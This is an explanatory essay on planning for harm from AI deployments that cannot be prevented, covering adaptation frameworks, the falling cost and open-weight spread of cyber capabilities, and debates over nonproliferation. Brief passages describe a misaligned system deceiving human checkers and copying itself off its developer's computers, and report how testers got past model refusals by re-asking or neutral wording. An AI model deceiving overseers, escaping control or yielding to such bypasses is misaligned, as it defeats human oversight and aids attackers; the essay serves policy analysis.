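# Resilience planning for dangerous AI deployments that cannot be prevented

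## What prevention, defence and resilience mean

Resilience planning for artificial intelligence (AI) means preparing for the harm that follows when laboratories and governments fail to keep a dangerous AI system out of use. Most of its tools lie outside the AI system. They include repairs to vulnerable software, early detection of disease outbreaks, backup power, insurance, and institutions that can respond to unprecedented problems. Resilience planning complements prevention, which means stopping anyone from developing a dangerous capability or keeping that capability from people who would misuse it.

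Planners assume that at least one dangerous deployment will occur whatever laboratories and governments do. Deployment means putting an AI system into use, and it is dangerous if it gives a harmful ability to people who will misuse it or if the system itself acts harmfully. The assumption does not imply that every dangerous system will be deployed, or that prevention is useless. Suppose, for illustration, that fifty groups would each obtain a model that helps them attack a power grid unless safeguards stopped them, and that the safeguards stop each group, independently, with a probability of 95%. The chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, but the safeguards reduce the expected number of successful groups from fifty to 2.5. A planner can therefore be nearly certain of a failure and still have excellent reason to fund the safeguards. Because two or three groups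 would still have the model, the grid also needs other protection against them.

### From development to impact

Much of the vocabulary for that "something else" comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which divides the route from an AI system to damage into five stages. In development, someone builds a system with a certain capability. In diffusion, the capability becomes available to various users. In use, someone operates the system in a way that could cause harm. The initial harm is the first harmful event, and the impact is the loss of life, financial loss or damage to national security that follows from it.

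Policymakers can intervene just before any of five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Measures taken before development or diffusion change which capabilities exist or who has them. Bernardi and colleagues call these measures capability-modifying; a plainer word is prevention. Measures taken before the three later stages are adaptation, which reduces the expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. Adaptation can be avoidance (before use), defence (before the initial harm) or remedy (before the wider impact).

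Their running example is spear phishing, the sending of deceptive emails tailored to a particular recipient. A criminal wants to use a new general-purpose model to write such emails in bulk and break into an arms manufacturer's systems. The model's developer has the first chance to stop this. It could decline to build a model with the relevant ability, or build one that refuses such requests and withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. At the diffusion stage, it could release the model gradually, offer it only through an interface it controls, and cut off customers who break the rules.

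If all of that fails and the criminal gets the model, avoidance means making the attack harder to carry out or less attractive. The manufacturer can make its staff's names and contact details difficult to find, and the state can credibly threaten punishment. If the emails go out anyway, defence means keeping them from working. The manufacturer can train its staff to recognise phishing, install tools that flag suspicious messages, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.

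If the criminal gets in anyway, the initial harm has happened, but worse could follow. The criminal might sell the documents to a foreign state, which could copy the weapon or learn how to exploit its weaknesses. One remedy is to have planted false documents among the real ones. Another is for governments to make working for the foreign state less attractive to staff with practical know-how, since documents are often of little use without that know-how. Bernardi's companion blog post, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, gives a more everyday variant in which the aim is financial fraud, spam filters are the defence, and insurance for the victims is the remedy.

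A measure counts as a "remedy" because of where it takes effect in the chain, but the work may have to be done much earlier. The decoy documents have to be in place before the theft, and insurance before the fraud. Prison sentences come after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues count them as avoidance because the prospect of punishment deters crime.

Other threats fit the same scheme, as these examples from Bernardi and colleagues illustrate.

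| Threat | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated election disinformation | Criminal penalties; checks that account holders are human | Public awareness campaigns; records of where an image came from | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new vote |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure by a terrorist group | International agreements on prosecution; better detection of intrusions | AI tools that find and repair software flaws; shared threat information | Backup power for hospitals; rehearsed repair plans; compensation |
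| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Limits on automating high-stakes decisions | Mandatory human review; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removing harmful AI systems from their roles; shared incident reports |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these lists as an aid to brainstorming and do not claim that any particular measure works. They also concede that there are several equally valid ways to divide the same sequence of events into stages. Their scheme does provide a test for telling prevention from adaptation. A model's refusal to write phishing emails is prevention, because it changes what the model's users can do. A filter on the recipient's mail server is adaptation, even if it is itself an AI model, because it leaves the sender's abilities unchanged.

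The distinction matters partly because prevention often blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Removing knowledge of virology from a model might hinder a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists working on disease. Measures further down the chain can target only the harmful use. One worry is that developers will treat society's defences as permission to take more risk. Bernardi and colleagues write that prevention is still crucial and that successful adaptation should not free developers to make risky deployment decisions.

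### The capacity to adapt

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for the measures and "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep producing them. A spam filter is an adaptation, while a mail provider adds to resilience if its staff notice a new kind of attack and have the money and authority to respond.

They describe this capacity as the ability to run a three-step cycle continually:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or worsens.
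2. Identify possible adaptive responses and assess them.
3. Implement the appropriate responses and measure how well they work.

The first step starts from a threat model, which describes one particular way an AI system could lead to harm. Evidence for it can come from registers of large training runs, tests of a model before release, statistics on where firms install AI, and reports of incidents. Early evidence leaves more time to respond. Two American government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread widely. The second step sometimes requires an invention, as the airbag was for car crashes, and planners have to weigh the cost of each response and its effect on beneficial uses. The third step depends on people across government, industry and the public understanding the measure, on institutions with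 the money and skill to carry it out, and often on cooperation between countries. The results are then measured, and the process returns to the first step.

Road safety is Bernardi's main precedent. Deaths rose with the number of motor vehicles, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. He credits seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, along with speed limits, safety campaigns and changed attitudes to drink-driving. But this progress was slow. Cars had been on the roads for more than half a century before deaths began to fall, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that society also took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its dangers. They acknowledge that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage might be permanent if a route to harm stays open even briefly. Much of the case for adaptation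 therefore depends on whether society can adapt to AI faster than it did to cars and cigarettes.

### Anticipation, resilience and the climate parallel

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared anticipation and resilience as strategies for dealing with the risks of technology. Anticipation means trying to foresee and prevent harm, while resilience means learning from harm and recovering in better shape. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy, but agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

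His argument rests on how much each strategy requires people to know. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if someone knows what the harm will be, how probable it is, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. They call these demands "large, often impossibly so". Resilience requires less foresight, but it needs resources that people can use for many purposes, such as wealth, energy, communications, knowledge and capable organisations.

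Bernardi and colleagues classify measures by their position on a causal chain, while Wildavsky classifies them by how much foresight they require. Hardening a power grid against a forecast attack is therefore adaptation in Bernardi's scheme and anticipation in Wildavsky's. A well-funded emergency service counts as resilience in both. A planner needs to distinguish defences built to a forecast from general capacity, because those defences may fail if the forecast is wrong, and general capacity costs money for years with no named threat to justify it.

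Wildavsky's preference for resilience also suits some risks better than others. The examples in *Risk and Safety* are mostly small or frequent harms, such as pesticide residues, chlorinated tap water and injuries at work. A society can learn from these because it survives each one and sees many of them. Learning from an engineered pandemic would involve far greater losses, and such a pandemic might well fall under his exception for large-scale harm.

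Climate policy is a closer match to the scheme of Bernardi and colleagues, who draw the parallel themselves. Climate mitigation reduces net carbon dioxide emissions and so tackles the risk at its source. Climate adaptation adjusts society to the warming that will happen anyway, for instance by building flood defences or planting different crops. Governments pursue both, and few people think adaptation justifies higher emissions. The shared vocabulary can be misleading, though, because AI researchers use "mitigation" for almost any measure that reduces a risk, including adaptive ones.

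The parallel is also weaker in two respects. Bernardi and colleagues note that the routes from AI to harm are much less direct and predictable than those in climate change, which makes it harder to know which defences to build. Criminals also look for ways around each new defence, so an adaptation to misuse can lose its value in a way that a flood barrier does not.

### Misuse, accidents and misaligned systems

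Harm can begin with a malicious person, an error, or a system that acts against the wishes of the people who built or run it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) separates these cases by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure. In a mistake, the system causes harm without recognising that it will. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes an outage.

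In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that pass human checks even though it has learned that they are wrong. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include instinct-like biases. They add structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems. Changing only one of these would not have prevented the harm. The cases can also combine, as when a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy itself off the developer's computers.

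The cause of the harm affects which adaptations are useful. The threat of prison may deter a criminal, but it cannot prevent an honest error, and there is little reason to expect it to restrain a misaligned system. Limits on access to money, laboratories or control systems could hinder both people and AI systems. A hospital's backup generator works no matter who or what cut the power. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to be the main protection against mistakes, and they think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

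The five-stage chain also fits misalignment poorly. Bernardi and colleagues say that "operation" would be a better word than "use" in some of these cases, because there may be no user. Their list of defences against loss of control includes research to ensure that AI systems act as people wish, which would ordinarily count as prevention because it changes the system itself. Their remedy, removing a harmful AI decision-maker from its role, assumes that people still have the power to do so.

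### Official uptake

By 2026 the idea had reached the main international assessments of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, gave societal resilience its own section. The series grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on this edition. The report comes close to the planning assumption when it states that risk management measures "will likely fail to prevent some AI-related incidents".

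They define resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. For cyberattacks, resisting could mean requiring a second proof of identity at login. Absorbing could mean isolating infected parts of a network while backup systems keep running, and recovering could mean restoring data from offline copies. Adapting could mean using incident reports to improve security before the next attack. This definition is broader than Bernardi's because it covers withstanding and recovering from harm as well as the capacity to adapt. Their examples of resistance also include an outside audit that flags risks before a system is deployed, which Bernardi's definition would place under prevention.

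Bengio, Clare and colleagues found little concrete research on whether these measures work against AI-related harm, and took their examples from precedents that did not involve AI. They also explain that the measures may be underfunded because the benefits of resilience spread across society, so no single company or agency has much reason to pay. The UK AI Security Institute offered a total of up to £4 million in grants for projects to safeguard societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that sum also covers other causes.

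The change is easiest to see in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by scientists, AI developers and government institutes. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), divided the field into risk assessment, development and control, with resilience as a short subsection under control. After a second meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience a fourth pillar, arguing that growing misuse and malfunction had shown prevention alone to be insufficient. They write that advanced AI "should be expected to cause some incidents and systemic harm" even with safeguards in place. They also recognise the problem that Wildavsky's strategy faces, which is that building resilience benefits from repeated practice but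 offers few opportunities for it. They propose treating today's smaller harms as practice for larger ones.

Neither document commits a government to anything. The Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the Consensus leaves policy research out of its scope. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many of the recent incidents behind the fourth pillar, and that developers lacked the incentive to apply them. To that extent nobody properly tried prevention, so the incidents are as much a reason to try harder at it as to prepare for further failures.

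## How dangerous AI capabilities spread

The planning assumption rests on the premise that nobody can permanently keep a dangerous capability away from everyone who would misuse it. Here, a capability means a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The best model in the world may stay in a few hands indefinitely, but a fixed capability is much harder to confine because it becomes cheaper to reproduce every year and some developers give it away.

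### Falling cost

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the fall in cost with a simple model. A developer spends a sum i on compute, the computation that goes into training. The performance p of the resulting AI model is

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

where fₕ converts dollars into computing operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ. Reaching a given performance therefore takes less money each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given sum also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

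One illustration uses three actors whose budgets never change: a large investor working at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. Any model above a certain level of performance has Capability X. At first nobody can train such a model. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has models far better than X requires, so a capability can become common while the large investor stays ahead.

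By the paper's figures, the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months from 2012 to 2022. At those rates, over six years, hardware would halve the cost of training three times and algorithms would halve it eight times, reducing it by a factor of 2¹¹, or 2,048. A training run costing $100 million, the upper figure reported for GPT-4, would cost about $28 million after one year, $8 million after two and $49,000 after six.

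Two real cases fit these rates reasonably well. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a fall of at least 200-fold, compared with the roughly 160-fold fall the rates predict. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, compared with a predicted thirteenth or so. But the algorithmic rate comes from image recognition, and the calculation leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts. Pilz and colleagues also point out that large training runs need skilled engineers as well as money.

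The access effect can be slower in practice because the model assumes that everyone shares in better algorithms, and developers can keep theirs secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about the design of GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods still spread, but only through leaks, staff who change employers, and rivals who find the same idea. Leading developers have also raised their spending quickly, which widens their lead but does not raise the price of Capability X.

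Running a model has become cheaper too. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) collects test results for more than 5,000 open models and finds that the model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. It also uses real cases to estimate the hardware needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns. Consumer machines could handle nearly all of them, and ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would be enough for even the upper estimates. The estimates assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters do the work well enough, which Puri concedes is not fully proven.

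### Released weights, theft and removed safeguards

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it. Attackers then need not wait for training to become cheap. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026), the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban customers, repair safeguards that turn out to be weak, or withdraw the model. Licences are a poor substitute for these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

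Open release also has benefits. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work. Some safety research, including some by AISI researchers, is possible only with the weights.

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can often undo this with a little further training. In many cases an attacker would not need to do even that. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused most openly malicious cyber requests. However, it refused none of ten neutrally worded tasks that involved building exploits, which are programs that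 take advantage of a software flaw.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was no harder to misuse. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so the comparison deserves some caution.

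Weights can also be stolen. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief who keeps the model secret spreads the capability to one more group, while one who posts it online has the same effect as an open release. Rivals can also copy some abilities without the weights through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did poorly at building exploits. If so, distillation transfers some abilities much better than others.

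### Gains made after training

A model's abilities also depend on what people do with it after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the limits of governing AI model by model, divides these later gains into three kinds: inference, systems and assets.

Inference gains come from letting a model do more computation on each problem. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small open model that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini this way. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The effect can be large in cyber work. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that rated models by the length of the tasks they could complete, measured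 in human working time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million.

Systems gains are improvements in capability that come from giving a model tools, elaborate prompts, or software that coordinates several copies of it. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. These methods cost little compared with training, and anyone can use them once they are public. They also help attackers who use closed models, such as the Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025.

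Asset gains require something that few people have, such as classified data or information on enhanced pathogens, so the worry is mostly about governments and other well-placed groups. Goemans and colleagues cite evidence that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

Tests on release day are therefore an unreliable guide to what a model will eventually do. A developer that discovers a dangerous new use of a closed model can restrict that use, but a new method of misusing an open-weight model works on every copy that people have already downloaded.

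### Measuring the open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI measured it for cyberattacks with 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for people with no security background to those for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as one released five months earlier.

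AISI also tested the models on attacks in simulated computer networks. One of these, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. From both kinds of test, AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

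The open models were also much cheaper. A full run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with the open model. Measuring the lag between open and closed models in months does not capture this advantage.

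AISI acknowledges several weaknesses in these tests. There were only a few simulated networks, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that stalled may have lacked hacking skill or the ability to stay on course through a long task. The testers also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Other groups have reached different figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. In October 2026, one of its researchers, Barry, did the same for cyber tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields in the spring.

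| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber, open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Cyber, 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
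| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. For each day of its study, Epoch AI compared the best open model available with earlier leading closed models and found the most recent date on which the closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled data to allow for uncertainty, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and when Epoch AI instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

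The choice of tests matters at least as much. DeepSeek's own published results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models. CAISI put it eight months behind, using a list of tests that was fixed in advance and included some that were not public. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Estimates based mainly on public tests therefore probably understate the lag.

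Results also depend on the length and difficulty of the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) finds that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a network attack test, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. In 41 exploit-building tasks, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that Kimi K3 still trails more in reliability over long operations than in security knowledge.

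The lag shows no clear trend. The cyber lag reported by AISI shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while the general lag reported by Epoch AI grew slightly, from an average of three months to four.

Using any of these figures as a forecast is also risky. They measure how long open models took to match past closed models, which is weak evidence of how long today's best closed models will stay ahead. AISI made this point about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026 and brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen up to then. In July, Mythos Preview still led GLM-5.2 by 57% to 21% on CAISI's exploit-building test.

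Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, at first only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for about two weeks because of the cyber risk, and they were public by the end of the month. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could about four months earlier. GLM-5.3 seems less skilled at this, however, because Barry's estimate suggests a lag of six or seven months, and counting back that far from August leads to a time before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

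The true lag may be longer than the measured one, because Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. Outsiders therefore may not know when a dangerous capability first appeared, which makes it harder to estimate how long they have before it spreads.

### From cyber to biology

AISI says its cyber results cannot be used to draw inferences about other capabilities. The evidence on biology is thin. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But the test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it is evidence about the model's safeguards, not about its ability to help someone make a weapon.

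CAISI's other results suggest that the lag varies widely between fields. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview were far apart at building exploits, but on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 91% and 93%, a difference within the margin of error. However, both scores are near the top of the scale, so the test can no longer distinguish the two models, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from laboratory work.

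There are reasons to expect dangerous biological capabilities to spread more slowly than cyber capabilities. A program can automatically check whether a software exploit works, which helps developers train models to write exploits, and a cyberattack happens entirely on computers. A biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill that can't be downloaded.

The cost of training, however, may be a much weaker barrier. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, and they warn that similar specialised tools could help people develop weapons. For such tools, access to data on dangerous pathogens may matter more than access to chips. Planners for biological risks therefore have no good reason to use the figure of 4 to 7 months.

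### Release decisions and falling prices

The falling cost of training explains little of the short lags in cyber. At the rates that Pilz and colleagues give, a $100 million training run would still cost about $48 million after seven months, far more than most criminals could afford. Capabilities have spread within months because a handful of well-funded companies trained comparable models and published the weights. Companies can choose to withhold the weights, as Z.ai briefly did with GLM-5.3.

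Even if every such company kept its weights secret and secure, at the same rates a group with $1 million could afford the $100 million capability after about three and a half years, and sooner if it needed only to adapt an older open model with better tools. Restrictions on chips or on publishing algorithms might lengthen the delay. Blocking access permanently would require those restrictions to keep working as costs fall and to cover every country with a capable developer. The premise that dangerous deployments cannot be prevented is therefore sound for capabilities that come from training general-purpose models on hardware that many people can buy, but weaker for those that depend on scarce data or laboratory skill.

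The argument that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, even if sound, doesn't establish when they will spread or that delay is futile. Access also does not by itself amount to harm. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they warned against taking this as proof of safety. A year later, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found that an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. How much damage such attacks do depends on the attackers' other resources and on how well protected their targets are when attackers gain the capability.

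## What prevention can achieve and how much time it buys

Even if a dangerous capability will eventually reach people who would misuse it, governments and developers have some influence over when. Some writers want them to keep it from those people indefinitely. Others think they can only delay its spread, and that the delay is valuable mainly because it gives time to build defences.

### The case for lasting controls

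*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the most detailed recent plan for lasting controls. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They want to keep terrorists and small rogue states from getting AI that could help them cause mass casualties, a goal they call nonproliferation, after the term in nuclear policy.

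Their case rests on the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders when both use the available technology. They would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. They think AI favours attackers in both biology and critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself long before anyone can develop a cure. In infrastructure, defenders have to deal with every software flaw because an attacker needs only one. Yet power and water companies often go years without installing patches, the software changes that remove security flaws, because their plants cannot stop running or the software's developer has gone out of business.

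Hendrycks and his co-authors propose three barriers. One is compute security, which means knowing where advanced AI chips are. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where their owners had declared them. Chips could also estimate their own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from known landmarks, and shut down if they were in the wrong country.

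*Superintelligence Strategy* defines information security as protecting model weights and research ideas. It calls for protection against well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees. It considers protection against a superpower's spies implausible, partly because attempting it would drive out the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. The paper treats publication as a greater concern because it cannot be reversed, and it calls for an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

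AI security covers the models that the public can use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would filter inputs and outputs. They would also check customers' identities, so that a working virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. Each layer can have weaknesses if the others compensate for them. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause significant harm.

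Hendrycks and colleagues point out that bitter rivals have cooperated on such controls before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia contain its unsecured uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country wanted terrorists to have them. China has the same reason to keep track of its AI chips. But several Chinese companies lawfully train capable models and publish the weights, and the international agreement is the only one of these proposals that would stop them.

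### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy, for example if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban the research, but scientists in other countries would make the same discovery, and if it confiscated glass and batteries, some people would hide them. Bombs would destroy cities until states either collapsed or watched everyone closely enough to stop each attempt.

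Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

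Ordinary prevention would fail in such a world because of what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. He thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people today. Even halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to many thousands, and halving the group would rarely bring it below that number.

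The remaining general solution is to intercept every attempt. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to review. Every country would have to take part, since one that refused could shelter an attacker. He adds that the system would take many years to build, so a society that waited for a clear threat before building it might be too late.

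Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He also doesn't say whether this kind of surveillance would be worth having, since it could help a despotic government stay in power. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Bostrom's argument supports intrusive policing only where no adequate defence exists. He says a period of vulnerability ends once protective technology can keep the damage to an acceptable level at a reasonable cost. Nobody has shown that such defences are impossible against AI-assisted cyberattacks or engineered diseases, and whether they are possible depends largely on software, medicine and infrastructure.

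### Toner's reply

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, answers Hendrycks and colleagues directly. Helen Toner is an AI policy researcher and a former member of OpenAI's board. She accepts four of the premises behind nonproliferation:

1. AI is becoming more capable, including at programming and scientific research.
2. At some point it could make massively harmful attacks much easier.
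3. There are enough people with bad intentions that some will try.
4. Society cannot reliably stop them at present, and a single attack could kill thousands or millions.

She rejects the conclusion that only strict, lasting control of access can deal with the danger. Such control has to cover a fixed capability, for example helping a novice to engineer smallpox. As the cost of that capability falls, more people can afford it, and the authorities have to watch all of them. The controls then reach further into ordinary life, and they become less effective because there are more places to miss.

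Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which nuclear bombs need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could guard a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear technology did not develop this way, which is one reason nuclear controls have lasted.

The cost estimates from Pilz and colleagues support her argument over several years, because a regulator that began with a handful of companies would have to add universities, start-ups and wealthy individuals. Her argument is weaker over a few months, because few companies publish model weights and a government can supervise those in its own territory without searching private homes.

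She is equally critical of people who think the matter is settled once controls are shown to be futile, because that does not address the four premises. She instead proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She admits that the buffer may be too short, particularly if several threats arrive together, and she does not extend the argument to AI systems that might themselves seize control.

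Defenders would still need to prepare even if they always had better AI than attackers, because a better model does not protect a water company that has never installed it. Toner thinks that relying on better AI instead of special preparation could work to some extent.

### The civil-liberties objection

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to the powers that lasting control would require. They regard a government intervention as more extraordinary the more it has of these three features:

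- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, not harm that has occurred.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product others might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose every preventive measure, but they want a stronger justification for the more extraordinary ones. They consider voluntary testing before release one of the less extraordinary measures and call export controls on chips modest. They think neither can delay the spread of a dangerous capability by more than a few months. To delay it longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then remote access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of such restrictions to say in advance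 where they would stop. They also expect later technologies to raise the same problem, so that powers granted for AI would become a permanent expansion of government.

Their main precedent is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. The comparison fits tools that find software flaws, since defenders use them too. It fits less well for a model that can design pathogens, because a treatment for a new pathogen takes longer to develop than a fix for a known software flaw.

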